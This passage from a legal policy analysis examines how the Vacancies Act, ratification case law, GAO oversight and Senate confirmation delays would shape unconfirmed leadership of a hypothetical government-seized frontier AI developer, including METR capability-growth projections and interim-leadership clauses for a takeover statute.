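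In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026), Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the Vacancies Act and the Appointments Clause both barred Kari Lake from serving as acting chief executive of the U.S. Agency for Global Media, "de jure or de facto". According to the Congressional Research Service, he also held that her actions in that role were void, although the government had tried to justify them with delegations of authority.

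### What escapes the penalty

Section 3348 covers only exclusive duties. Appeals courts favour a narrow reading, which leaves most of what an official does outside the section. In March 2026, a New Jersey trial judge described the result as a "two-tiered system", in which unlawful exercises of exclusive duties are void and unlawful exercises of other duties are only voidable.

The penalty also covers only an "action", which the Act defines with a list from general administrative law: an agency "rule, order, license, sanction, relief, or the equivalent", the denial of any of these, and a failure to act. Much of the work of running an AI company does not obviously fit this definition. Setting research priorities or starting a training run looks more like management than a rule or an order, though a challenger could argue that a formal approval is "the equivalent" of one.

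Congress exempted some offices from section 3348 altogether:

- the general counsels of the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Labor Relations Authority
- Senate-confirmed inspectors general
- Senate-confirmed chief financial officers
- any office whose duties a statute expressly forbids the agency head to perform

These officials are supposed to be independent of the agency's leadership. If section 3348 applied to them, the agency head would take over their exclusive duties whenever no lawful acting official was in place. The labor board's members, for example, judge the cases that its general counsel brings, so they should not also decide which cases to bring.

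The exemption gives an unlawful acting official only limited protection. In *NLRB v. SW General*, the Supreme Court did not decide what happens to the acts of people serving unlawfully in exempt offices. The D.C. Circuit had assumed that Lafe Solomon's complaint against SW General was only voidable, but it rejected the government's defences and still ruled for the company. In *NLRB v. Newark Electric* (2021), the Second Circuit held that an acting general counsel's acts are not "automatically void" and that a lawful successor may ratify them.

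The last exemption could have an unintended effect in a takeover statute. Suppose Congress created a Senate-confirmed safety officer inside the Frontier AI Administration and barred the Administrator from doing the job, to protect the officer's independence. That bar would also exempt the office from section 3348, so if someone served unlawfully as acting safety officer and approved a dangerous release, the approval would not be automatically void.

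### How the bump stock rule survived

The Third Circuit's *Kajmowicz v. Whitaker* (2022) shows how a later official can save a decision despite the ban on ratification. As acting Attorney General, Matthew Whitaker issued a rule that gave owners of bump stocks until 26 March 2019 to surrender or destroy them. Garrett Kajmowicz, who owned two, sued a few weeks before the deadline and argued that Whitaker had never lawfully held the post.

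The Senate confirmed William Barr as Attorney General in February, and he ratified the rule in March. He wrote that he had studied the record before Whitaker and reevaluated it "without any deference" to the earlier decision. The court said that for a ratification to be valid, the official must have the power to take the action when ratifying it, must know fully what the earlier decision was, and must make "a detached and considered affirmation" of it. Kajmowicz did not dispute that Barr had met these conditions.

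He argued instead that section 3348 prohibited the ratification. Judge Marjorie Rendell rejected this because the gun laws let the Attorney General pass the rulemaking power to subordinates, and the Attorney General had given it to the director of the federal firearms bureau in 2003. The power was therefore not exclusive, so section 3348 did not prohibit the ratification. Rendell limited the holding to this power and left open whether a general delegation statute is enough on its own to make a duty non-exclusive.

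Rendell also worried that a broader penalty would "effectively cripple" the federal government. She cited Anne Joseph O'Connell's observation that the Act can treat an official who violates it more harshly than one who serves unconstitutionally, since only the second can plead harmless error. Kajmowicz argued that the narrow reading would make the Act ineffective, and the court replied that he should raise that concern with Congress.

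The court never decided whether Whitaker had served lawfully. Kajmowicz asked it to rule anyway, because a President could make the same kind of appointment again, but Rendell held that the ratification had defeated his claim on the merits. An administration can therefore use ratification both to save a decision and to avoid a ruling on whether the person who made it served lawfully. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024, in *Garland v. Cargill*, for reasons unrelated to Whitaker.

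The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Gonzales & Gonzales Bonds & Ins. Agency, Inc. v. USDHS* (2024). Chad Wolf had issued a rule that let the Department of Homeland Security refuse business from certain firms that guarantee immigration bonds. The court agreed that Wolf had no authority to issue the rule, but held that Alejandro Mayorkas, the confirmed Secretary, had cured the defect by ratifying it in 2021. Judge Morgan Christen wrote in dissent that the majority had made the Act a "near dead letter", and the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed* quoted the phrase with approval.

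Christen's criticism is fair, since the Senate committee clearly wanted to stop successors from ratifying unlawful acts. But the ruling binds trial judges in San Francisco, where a seized developer might well sue. In Example A, the Secretary of Commerce could probably ratify most of an unlawful acting head's decisions about the company, provided the executive order let the Secretary exercise the same powers. The Secretary would need to read the record and reach an independent view, because the company could argue that a one-line endorsement involved no reconsideration.

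### Who can enforce the Act

The Vacancies Act contains no procedure for removing an unlawful acting official. Someone injured by the official's action must sue, and Congress expected such lawsuits to be the main means of enforcement. A general objection to how the President fills vacancies is not enough to support a lawsuit. Kajmowicz also challenged what he called a presidential "policy" of unlawful acting appointments, but the trial judge dismissed that claim because any future injury to him was too speculative.

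GAO has a narrower role. Agencies must report their vacancies to GAO and to Congress. If the Comptroller General determines that an acting official has exceeded the time limit, GAO must tell Congress, the President and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Comptroller General isn't required to make such a determination, and that GAO depends partly on what agencies report. In 2019 GAO suggested that agencies were not reporting everything they should.

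GAO sent three of these letters in September and October 2026.

| Letter | Official | What GAO found | Was the violation continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, B-338093, 17 September | Mark Priebe, acting inspector general at the Education Department | He served past the limit from 7 December 2025 to 7 April 2026 | No. He returned on 12 May, with a nomination pending |
| GAO, B-338097, 17 September | Duane Townsend, in the Commerce Department inspector general's office | He used the acting title in a memo sent with a report on 1 December 2025 | No |
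| GAO, B-338094, 1 October | Matthew Soldner, acting director of the Institute of Education Sciences | He had served past the limit since 19 November 2025 | Yes |

GAO is slow to send these letters. Soldner had overstayed by more than ten months when GAO wrote to the President about him. If the acting Under Secretary in Example A overstayed from 27 September 2027 and GAO took as long, its letter would arrive in August 2028.

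GAO's view can also depend heavily on a title. It found a violation in Townsend's use of "acting" on a single memo. In May 2026, answering a request from Congress, it found no violation at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where the person in charge was called the "Senior Official Performing the Duties of the Administrator". GAO might never issue a letter reporting a violation by a delegate who ran a seized AI company under a similar title.

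GAO cannot remove anyone or cancel a decision, but its findings can embarrass an agency into changing course. In March 2018, one day before a House hearing on the vacancy, GAO reported that Nancy Berryhill had served as acting Commissioner of Social Security past the legal time limit. Berryhill reportedly gave up the acting title soon afterwards and returned to her post as a deputy commissioner, but she kept signing documents as the official performing the duties "not reserved to the Commissioner".

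The leadership of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) may soon change. Heckman (2026), in *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*, reported on 16 November that President Trump had chosen Eric Ueland, a White House budget official, to run GAO for a 15-year term. GAO has challenged several of the administration's spending and workforce decisions. Even if Ueland proved independent, a company with a grievance against its acting head would do better to rely on a lawsuit than on GAO.

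### Why some prosecutions survived and others did not

The disputes over U.S. attorneys have forced judges to decide what happens to work done under a leader who is serving unlawfully. Judges disqualified Alina Habba in New Jersey and Sigal Chattah in Nevada from supervising criminal cases but left the indictments in place, so other prosecutors could continue the cases. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Julien Giraud, Jr* (2025), the case against the two Girauds dated from 2024, before Habba took office, and she had no part in bringing it.

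Lindsey Halligan's cases ended differently. Halligan, a former White House aide, had never worked as a prosecutor when Attorney General Pam Bondi made her interim U.S. attorney for the Eastern District of Virginia in September 2025. Her predecessor had resigned under pressure to charge two of the President's opponents, former FBI director James Comey and New York Attorney General Letitia James. Halligan soon obtained indictments of both. She appeared before the grand jury in James's case about two weeks after her appointment, according to *United States v. James* (E.D. Va. 2025).

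Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both indictments on 24 November 2025. She found that Bondi had exceeded her authority under 28 U.S.C. 546, the statute on interim U.S. attorneys (Boleman, 2025, *Judge*). Currie held that the 120 days the statute allows had run out in May 2025, four months before Halligan's appointment. Section 3348 of the Vacancies Act therefore did not decide the case.

Currie went further than the judges in New Jersey and Nevada because Halligan had secured both indictments alone, according to Goudsward (2026), in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*. No lawfully appointed prosecutor had taken part, so removing Halligan would have left the indictments with no valid basis. Bondi had tried to ratify them afterward, but Currie rejected this. If later approval were enough, she wrote in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, the government "could send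 any private citizen off the street" into a grand jury room.

On appeal, the Justice Department called the problem at most a "paperwork mistake" that had not harmed either defendant and that Bondi had since "cured several times over" (Burnson 2026, *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*). The Fourth Circuit heard the case on 15 September 2026. Two of the three judges seemed to agree that the appointment had doomed the indictments, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The court had apparently not ruled by the end of October.

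Currie's dismissal formally allowed the government to bring the charges again. In practice it may have ended both cases, because two grand juries declined to indict James again and the time limit for charging Comey has run out, according to Newser's *DOJ Taking Comey, James Indictments to Appeals Court*.

The Second Circuit's decision on John Sarcone fits the same pattern. *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James* (Hausmann, 2026) explains that Sarcone had sought the subpoenas against James himself, so his lack of authority invalidated them, and his investigations cannot go forward. A decision is most open to challenge when the unlawful official made it alone. In a takeover, the Secretary of Commerce could protect important orders by personally reviewing and signing them when they are issued, if the Secretary has the power to issue them.

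### What a court could undo at a seized developer

Suppose the President in Example A nominates nobody and the acting Under Secretary keeps running the company after the time limit expires. Section 3348 would probably not void decisions about the company, because the power to make them comes from an executive order and is not an exclusive duty. A challenger would have to rely on the exclusivity rule in section 3347 or on general administrative law, and the government could respond by ratifying the decisions. In Example B, if the takeover statute reserved model releases to the Administrator and the Act covered the new office, a release approval by an acting Administrator serving unlawfully would be void.

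Either ruling might come too late to matter, because a court can cancel a legal permission or a command but has much less power over information that has already spread.

| Act of the unlawful head | What a court could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A rule limiting who may buy access to a model | Set the rule aside | Sales lost in the meantime |
| An order making a cloud company supply computing power | Cancel the order | Computing time already used |
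| A licence for a contractor to use a model | Cancel the licence | Whatever the contractor has already made with it |
| A finished training run | Restrict the use of the model, or perhaps order its deletion | The money spent and the knowledge gained |
| Weights copied to another government | Order US officials to stop sharing them | The foreign copy |
| Weights published for anyone to download | Order the agency to take them down | Every copy already downloaded |

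How the company releases a model therefore matters as much as who approves the release. If customers reach the model only through the company's own servers, a judge can order the company to switch off access, but nobody can switch off access to a model once its weights are public.

Handing over bump stocks was easier to reverse than publishing model weights would be. Kajmowicz gave up his two bump stocks in March 2019, and the firearms bureau kept them safe while the challenges continued, so it could have returned them if he had won. No similar precaution exists for published weights. An opponent would need an emergency order before the release, and might have only days to get one if the acting head gave little notice.

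Someone with standing would also have to ask for that order. The company is the obvious plaintiff, but its lawyers would report to the acting head. Its former owners could sue over the loss of their property or profits, as the shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. An executive the acting head dismissed could sue too, as Sara Aviel did at the Inter-American Foundation. So could a cloud company ordered to supply computing power, or a customer whose contract the acting head cancelled.

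People whose only objection was that a release seemed dangerous would have a much harder time establishing standing. A biologist who thought the model could help terrorists make a pathogen would have to show a concrete and imminent personal injury, and a judge would probably call the threat speculative. Members of Congress might sue instead, as senators did in 1973 to remove Howard Phillips from the Office of Economic Opportunity, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that legislators may lack standing.

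## How long unconfirmed leadership lasts in practice, and what it does

Most acting heads of Cabinet departments serve for weeks, far less time than the law allows. In lower-ranking posts, such as the Under Secretary post in Example A, unconfirmed officials have sometimes stayed in charge for years.

### How often acting officials serve, and for how long

The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell's database in *Actings* (2020) lists 171 confirmed secretaries, 147 acting secretaries and three recess appointees who ran Cabinet departments between January 1981 and January 2020. Many of the acting secretaries served only a few days around an inauguration, so the last two columns of the table leave out anyone who served less than ten days.

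| President | Confirmed secretaries | Acting secretaries | Acting for ten days or more | Their average service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 33 | 25 | 11 | 50 days |
| George H.W. Bush | 20 | 20 | 16 | 55 days |
| Clinton | 28 | 27 | 11 | 80 days |
| George W. Bush | 34 | 22 | 13 | 50 days |
| Obama | 32 | 23 | 14 | 75 days |
| Trump, first three years | 24 | 30 | 27 | 60 days |

Confirmed secretaries under the first five of these Presidents served for between 2.7 and 3.9 years on average.

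President Trump had many more acting secretaries than usual, but they did not stay unusually long. Departments lacked a confirmed secretary for 9.9% of his first three years, compared with 2.7% of Obama's presidency and 1.6% of George W. Bush's. Republicans controlled the Senate throughout those three years, so a hostile majority cannot explain the difference.

Kevin McAleenan at Homeland Security and Rebecca Blank at Commerce were the longest-serving acting secretaries, at about 215 days each. The Commerce Department then went about 130 days in 2013 with no confirmed or acting secretary, because the Vacancies Act's time limit expired before Obama formally nominated Penny Pritzker. A similar gap would be awkward in Example A, where the Secretary of Commerce supervises whoever runs the AI company.

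Below Cabinet level, unconfirmed leadership is more common and can last much longer. Daniel Elwell was acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration for 19 months from January 2018, through the crisis over the safety of Boeing's 737 Max. The agency has its own succession law, which sets no time limit.

In a 2019 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work, O’Connell checked who held 301 Senate-confirmed posts in the Cabinet departments on 15 April that year. Confirmed officials held 64.1% of them and acting officials held 13.3%. The other 22.6% had neither, and agencies presumably covered most of those by delegating their duties. If Example A followed this pattern, a delegate would be more likely than an acting Under Secretary to run the company.

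### Vacancies and confirmation times in 2025 and 2026

By late November 2026, nearly 100 of about 300 senior posts in the Cabinet departments had no confirmed holder, according to Politico figures in Political Wire's *Time Is Running Out for Trump’s Unconfirmed Nominees* (2026). That rate is not unusual, since the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government, put the normal share at 30% or more in *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). But only 29 of the nearly 100 posts had a nominee before the Senate.

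Trump had made 578 nominations by July 2026, fewer than any President since at least Reagan at the same point, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quiet Chaos*. Meanwhile, 27 confirmed officials had already left the Cabinet departments, compared with an average of about four under George W. Bush, Obama and Biden. Those who left had served for eight months on average. (That average is bound to be low, since nobody could have served longer than 18 months.)

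Estimates of how long confirmation takes vary with the period they cover. The Partnership for Public Service's *Ready, Set...Wait* (2025) calculated an average of 49 days in Reagan's first term, 161 in Trump's first and 193 under Biden. In September 2025 Sen. Britt's office (2025) put the average for Trump's second term at 94 days. By February 2026 it had reached 157 days, according to the Partnership's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*. Early averages tend to be low because they leave out nominees who are still waiting.

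If the President in Example A nominated someone on the day of the takeover and the Senate took 157 days, the company would have a confirmed head on 5 August 2027. At Biden's average of 193 days, the date would be 10 September. Both dates fall within the first 210 days of acting service, so if the company still had an acting head after two years, the cause would probably be a late nomination or the Senate's refusal to act.

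Republicans blamed Democratic obstruction for the slow pace in 2025. Sen. Britt's office complained that all 135 of Trump's confirmations to that point had required a roll-call vote, while 292 of Obama's nominees had passed by voice vote in his first 200 days. The Senate did take many more recorded votes under Trump. Before September 2025 it held 253 on his executive nominees, nearly ten times as many as on Obama's in the same period.

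That month Republicans changed the rules so that the Senate could confirm a group of nominees in one vote. In the following months the Senate held only 36 recorded votes on executive nominees but confirmed more people than in the same period of any administration since at least Obama's. In December it approved a package of 97 nominees by 53 votes to 47, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The change sped up votes on the Senate floor but not the work of committees, where senators vet nominees and many nominations stall. The average wait could therefore still reach a record for that stage of a presidency.

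### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 elections (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026). They will have a 56 to 44 majority, according to Thomas's *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority* (2026).

In both examples, the takeover would happen about two months after the new Senate convenes. Even if every Republican supported the President's choice to run the company, the nominee would need six Democratic votes and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. Democrats would also chair the committee that held the hearing and would decide whether to schedule a vote. The new rule for group votes would be of little use to the President, because the Democratic majority would decide whether to bring a group to the floor.

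This was already affecting nominations in November. *FDA will have to wait for a permanent commissioner* (Shutt, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination to lead the Food and Drug Administration before a committee could vote on it, and that Republican Senator Bill Cassidy said the next confirmation would fall to Democrats.

Democratic senators would have good reasons to closely examine anyone nominated to run a seized AI developer. But rejecting the first or second nominee would prolong the acting head's service, so senators who disliked both the nominee and the acting head might prefer the nominee, whom they could question under oath.

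### What vacancies do to agencies

Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts tended to get lower performance ratings from federal executives who work closely with those agencies. The ratings can be compared across agencies, which is hard to do with most measures of government performance.

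The drop can be large when vacancies last for years. Piper and Lewis (2022) found that agencies with vacancies of three to four years scored about one standard deviation lower than those with consistent confirmed leadership. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average agency to roughly the bottom sixth. Piper and Lewis thought the most likely causes were leaders planning only for the short term, lower morale, and outside groups putting less effort into working with the agency.

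These results do not show that an acting head would run an AI company badly. In this research, a post is vacant whenever no Senate-confirmed official holds it, even if a capable acting official fills it or the agency has delegated its duties. The lower ratings could come mostly from posts where nobody is doing the job. Vacancies and low ratings could also occur together because good candidates avoid troubled agencies or because Presidents neglect the agencies they care least about. Such neglect would be unlikely at a frontier AI developer that the President had just seized.

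The best evidence about acting officials comes from interviews and surveys. For the Administrative Conference, O'Connell interviewed 19 former acting officials, most of whom said they had not hesitated to carry out their duties. GAO surveyed acting inspectors general, and all but one believed that their temporary status had not affected their office's ability to plan and do its work. But almost a quarter of their employees disagreed, and nearly half of the acting inspectors general thought their temporary status had made managing staff harder. The employees' answers probably deserve more weight, because people are not the best judges of their own performance.

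In a takeover, the alternative to an acting head changes over time. On 1 March no confirmed head is available, so the alternative is an empty office or a delegate, and the research gives no reason to prefer an empty office. Two years later, the alternative is a nominee whom the Senate could have confirmed in the meantime. The findings on long vacancies are then more relevant, although even 884 days is shorter than the vacancies that Piper and Lewis associated with the largest drop.

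### Vacancies that suit the President

In *Control without Confirmation*, Kinane (2021) collected data on vacancies in 15 departments from 1977 to 2016 and argued that Presidents deliberately leave some posts empty and give others to temporary officials. An earlier draft of the paper found that Presidents were more likely to use temporary officials when they wanted to expand what an agency did. Expansion requires someone to sign the orders, whereas an empty office may suit a President who wants an agency to do less.

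Kinane reported in a summary for the USC Bedrosian Center that nearly 40% of the vacancies agencies disclosed to GAO between 1996 and 2016 never led to a nomination. Temporary officials filled 60% of those posts. This doesn't prove that a President deliberately avoided a nomination in any single case, since a President may fail to nominate because nobody suitable will take the job.

President Obama fairly clearly intended to leave the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, under an unconfirmed leader. Thomas Brandon became its acting director in 2015. When his 210 days ran out, he gave up the acting title and kept running the bureau under delegated authority. According to O'Connell, Obama chose not to nominate anyone, which let the administration pursue its gun violence policies without a confirmation fight in a Republican Senate. Brandon then led the bureau for more than two years under Trump.

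An administration that seized an AI developer to use its models would fit the pattern Kinane describes. It would want somebody in charge, and after January 2027 it would have an obvious reason to avoid a confirmation hearing.

### The case for acting heads

Acting officials keep an agency working during the often slow process of nomination and Senate confirmation. A seized developer would need someone on the first morning who could approve payments and tell staff whether a training run should continue. Even the shortest average above, Reagan's 49 days, would be too long to wait.

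A career official may also know the agency better than a political nominee. O'Connell argues that acting leaders can provide continuity, because confirmed leaders often do not stay long, and that acting leaders sometimes serve the Senate's interests. In 2018, for example, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had an acting head with support from both parties, and senators seemed in no hurry to replace him with Trump's nominee.

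The argument from expertise is weaker for an AI company. A career scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would know the institute, but not how to run a business that trains frontier models. The company's own executives have that knowledge, but the Act makes them ineligible. There are also fewer experienced career officials to choose from, with the senior career service at its smallest in at least 25 years, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*.

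Senate delay doesn't excuse every vacancy either, since about 70 of the posts vacant in November 2026 had no nominee. Republicans still controlled the Senate at the time, so the President had little reason to think a hostile chamber made nominations pointless.

### The case against them

Staff and outsiders often take acting officials less seriously than confirmed ones. Staff who expect a new boss within months have reason to wait before carrying out a disputed order, and outsiders may doubt that a temporary head's promises will last. O'Connell told TIME in 2019 that she was not sure acting officials helped a President achieve his objectives, because they had less influence in their agencies and more trouble enacting policy. At an AI company, researchers with offers from competitors might leave before learning who the permanent head would be.

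Not all acting officials have this weakness. Andrew Wheeler moved to stop two of his predecessor's major projects within weeks of becoming acting head of the Environmental Protection Agency. But Wheeler was a Senate-confirmed deputy with the President's support. A laboratory manager who took over automatically might be more cautious.

Temporary leaders also have little reason to start work that will produce results only after they leave. The Partnership for Public Service argues that they therefore put off long-range planning. At an AI developer, they might neglect security improvements or safety research that would take two years and put the available computing power into a model that could be ready by summer.

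Critics also worry that an acting head will depend too much on the President. In his first term, Trump said of acting officials, "It gives me more flexibility." A President can dismiss most confirmed heads as easily as acting ones, but an acting head who has never faced the Senate may owe the job entirely to the President, who can replace them the same day with another eligible person. *Strategy and Consequences of the “Broken” Appointments Process*, a doctoral dissertation, found that acting officials whom the President picks over the default successor are a ready substitute for confirmed ones in controlling an agency's operations.

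Some acting officials have still been independent. O'Connell cites Chuck Rosenberg, who led the Drug Enforcement Administration for years under Obama and Trump and had a reputation for disagreeing with the White House. An official who does not want the permanent job may find it easier to say no.

The most serious objection in a takeover is that nobody has to examine the acting head's fitness in public. Senators could ask a nominee what tests a model should pass before release, whether the company would build weapons, and what financial interests the nominee had in its competitors. The answers would be on the record before the nominee had any power. A committee can summon an acting head to testify later, but it cannot stop that person from taking the job.

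These objections don't make acting leadership a bad choice in the first weeks, when the company needs a decision-maker and no nominee could be ready. They grow stronger as the months pass, particularly if the President has not nominated anyone.

### How far AI could advance under an acting head

Congress chose the 210-day limit in 1998 for the government as a whole. A frontier AI developer's work might change considerably in that time, whereas an agency that regulates savings banks does much the same work throughout.

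METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need to complete them.

If the trend continued, the length would double every 3.6 months. It would grow by a factor of about 3.8 in 210 days (6.9 months, or 1.92 doublings) and by a factor of about 270 in the 884 days that an acting head could serve with two failed nominations (about 29 months, or 8.07 doublings).

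| Period | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average service of Trump's first-term acting secretaries, leaving out the shortest | 60 | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| Average wait for confirmation, February 2026 | 157 | 1.4 | 2.7 times |
| First period of acting service | 210 | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| Acting service with two failed nominations | 884 | 8.1 | About 270 times |

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Starting from that figure, they would reach about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, after 210 days. After 884 days they would reach more than 7,000 hours, or over three years of full-time work for one person.

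The longer projection is much less reliable because a small change in the doubling time compounds over eight doublings. If task length doubled every six months, it would grow 2.2 times in 210 days and only about 29 times in 884. METR's measure also covers a limited range of tasks, and a model that fails half the time may not be fit to do them unsupervised. A longer task length also doesn't translate directly into danger. A model could become 270 times better by this measure without becoming 270 times more harmful, or it could acquire a dangerous skill after a single doubling.

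The arithmetic also doesn't show whether an unconfirmed head would make worse decisions than a confirmed one. Models would improve just as quickly under a confirmed Under Secretary, who might well stay longer than 884 days. The Senate's judgement of that person would go out of date too, but senators would at least have had a chance to make one.

The projection is more useful for working out which decisions an acting head might face. In the first 210 days these would probably include:

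- who may have access to the model weights, and how to protect them during the change of control
- whether to finish a training run that was under way on 1 March, and whether to release the resulting model
- which government agencies may use the company's models, and for what
- which executives and researchers to keep, and whether to honour existing contracts with customers

An acting head who stayed for 884 days would probably also have to decide:

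- whether to train and release several further generations of models
- how much of the company's research to hand over to AI systems, including research on their own successors
- whether to commit to data centres that would take years to build and pay for
- whether to share weights with allied governments
- whether to recommend returning the company to private owners

If a nominee came before the Senate in the autumn of 2027, senators could ask about most of the decisions on the second list before anyone had made them. In the 884-day timetable, the Senate returns both nominations without a vote, and the acting head makes those decisions.

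## Writing interim leadership rules into a takeover statute

In Example B, Congress could avoid many of these problems by including a transitional clause in the takeover statute to specify who runs the Frontier AI Administration until the Senate confirms the first Administrator. Without that clause, the President would have to rely on the Vacancies Act, which may not apply to an office no one has held. GAO and the Justice Department agreed in 1978 that the old Act did not, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority to Exercise the Powers* (2011) that the current Act probably does not either.

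### How Congress has staffed new agencies

| Statute | Who could run a new office at first | Limit on time | Limit on powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy Organization Act (1977) | Officials the Senate had confirmed to other posts | None | None |
| Homeland Security Act (2002) | The same, with a wider choice | The President had to choose them during a transition period | None |
| Housing and Economic Recovery Act (2008) | The head of the predecessor agency | None | None |
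| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | The Secretary of the Treasury | None | Only the powers in one part of the Act |

The Energy clause repeated a formula from a 1974 law, now *15 U.S.C. § 770*. The clause let the President choose acting officials from among those who already held a Senate-confirmed post when the department opened, and they could serve "until the office is filled". For Homeland Security, the U.S. Code's *Transitional authorities* section also lets the President choose officials whom the Senate confirmed later.

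When the Department of Energy opened on 1 October 1977, the Senate had confirmed only its Secretary. The President used the Energy clause to fill several posts with confirmed officials from the agencies that the department replaced. Those agencies had no confirmed officials for other posts, including general counsel and inspector general, so the Secretary chose people for them without using the clause. GAO's *Department of Energy—Acting Officials' Status and Authority* (1978) examined five acting officials and concluded that four had no legal authority, because the Senate had never confirmed them to any post. It advised the Secretary to consider ratifying their decisions.

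The Justice Department's *Department of Energy—Appointment of Interim Officers* (1978) disagreed within days. The clause said the President "may" designate confirmed officials, so the department read it as one option among several. It argued that confirmed officials from unrelated agencies would have lacked the technical knowledge and could have served only part-time.

GAO had the better reading, because a limit to confirmed officials means little if the Secretary can install anyone else. But the Justice Department's practical complaint was sound, since a clause that allows only confirmed officials may leave the President with nobody suitable.

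The 2008 housing law avoided that problem by keeping an experienced person in charge. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the old housing regulator was to "act for all purposes as, and with the full powers of, the Director" of the new Federal Housing Finance Agency. The agency had a head on its first day, and it took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later that year. But the clause covered only that person. After that person resigned in 2009, the agency's ordinary succession law allowed Edward DeMarco to serve as acting director for a long time.

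### The consumer bureau before its first director

The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on 21 July 2010, let the Treasury Secretary, then Timothy Geithner, perform some of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's functions until the Senate confirmed the bureau's first director.

President Obama did not nominate a director at first. In September he made Elizabeth Warren, the Harvard law professor who had proposed the bureau, an assistant to the President and a special adviser to Geithner. Neither job needed Senate confirmation. In *Remarks on the Appointment of Elizabeth Warren as Assistant to the President*, Obama (2010) said Warren would "help oversee all aspects of the Bureau's creation", including hiring and policy, and help him choose the director.

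Warren's legal authority came from Geithner, who had delegated his interim powers to her and other Treasury officials. Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, found no written delegation apart from standing orders and an agreement on funding. Treasury's general counsel said the law did not require one. Warren reported to Geithner, and they spoke at least seven times in roughly the first three months.

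Most of the bureau's powers took effect a year after the Act became law. In the meantime Warren's team hired staff, collected consumer complaints and asked the Federal Reserve for about $33 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, by May 2011 the bureau had not proposed a rule, entered into a binding enforcement action or tried to supervise a financial company.

On 21 July 2011 the bureau took over consumer protection powers from other regulators. Geithner could use these to write rules under 18 existing consumer laws and have the bureau examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets. But the interim clause covered only the part of the Act that transferred old powers, so he could not use most of the new powers Congress had created for the bureau, such as supervising payday lenders and mortgage brokers or banning abusive practices across consumer finance.

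The boundary was hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service thought Geithner could probably ban unfair practices in certain mortgages, because an older law allowed it, but could not do the same for student loans.

Warren left that summer. Raj Date, a former banker, took over as special adviser on 1 August and led daily operations, according to the CFPB's *Treasury Department Announces Plans for Leadership Transition*. In American Banker's *The CFPB's First Year and Future Challenges*, Date lamented that the bureau still could not regulate nonbank lenders because the Senate had not confirmed a director. Senators who disliked the bureau could therefore keep payday lenders outside its supervision by not confirming anyone.

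Obama nominated Richard Cordray in July 2011 and gave him a recess appointment on 4 January 2012. The appointment was invalid for the same reason as the labor board appointments Obama made that day, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Noel Canning*. The Senate confirmed Cordray on 16 July 2013, almost three years after the Act became law. In August he ratified everything he had done as a recess appointee.

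Chance Gordon, a California lawyer, challenged that ratification in court. The bureau had sued him in July 2012 over a mortgage relief scheme and won an order for $11.4 million. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Gordon* (Owens and Ikuta 2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Cordray's confirmation and ratification had cured the defect, but it sent the amount back for reconsideration. Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented because she thought the bureau had no power to sue while its director was invalidly appointed. The ruling came almost four years after the bureau sued, and a takeover statute should not leave an AI company's decisions in doubt for that long.

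### Who should act as Administrator

If Congress copied the 2008 housing law, it might put the developer's chief executive in charge, as head of the "predecessor". The executive would know the company better than any official, but might own its stock or oppose the takeover. That law guards against financial conflicts by barring the agency's director and deputies from having a financial interest in the companies they regulate.

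The Constitution also bars Congress from appointing officers itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that election commissioners whom Congress had appointed could not enforce the law in court. Unlike the housing regulator's head, a private chief executive does not already hold a federal office with similar duties. The executive could instead stay on as a senior employee under an acting Administrator.

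A Cabinet secretary is a legally safer choice because the Senate has already confirmed that person. But a secretary has a department to run and will probably delegate the work, as Geithner did.

The best arrangement lets the President choose either a Senate-confirmed official or an experienced senior employee from a department that works on AI, with the Secretary of Commerce taking over automatically if the President chooses nobody. This widens the choice that proved too narrow in 1977. However, the Senate may never have confirmed the senior employee, so a challenger could argue that the person cannot lawfully act as a principal officer. That argument has mostly failed in court, and it would be weaker still if Congress placed the agency under the Secretary.

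The clause also has to expressly replace the Vacancies Act until the first Administrator takes office. When the housing agency's director resigned in 2019, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) considered the agency's own law and the Vacancies Act "each potentially available". If a takeover statute also left the Vacancies Act available, the President might use it to avoid the statute's limits.

### Time limits and the Senate

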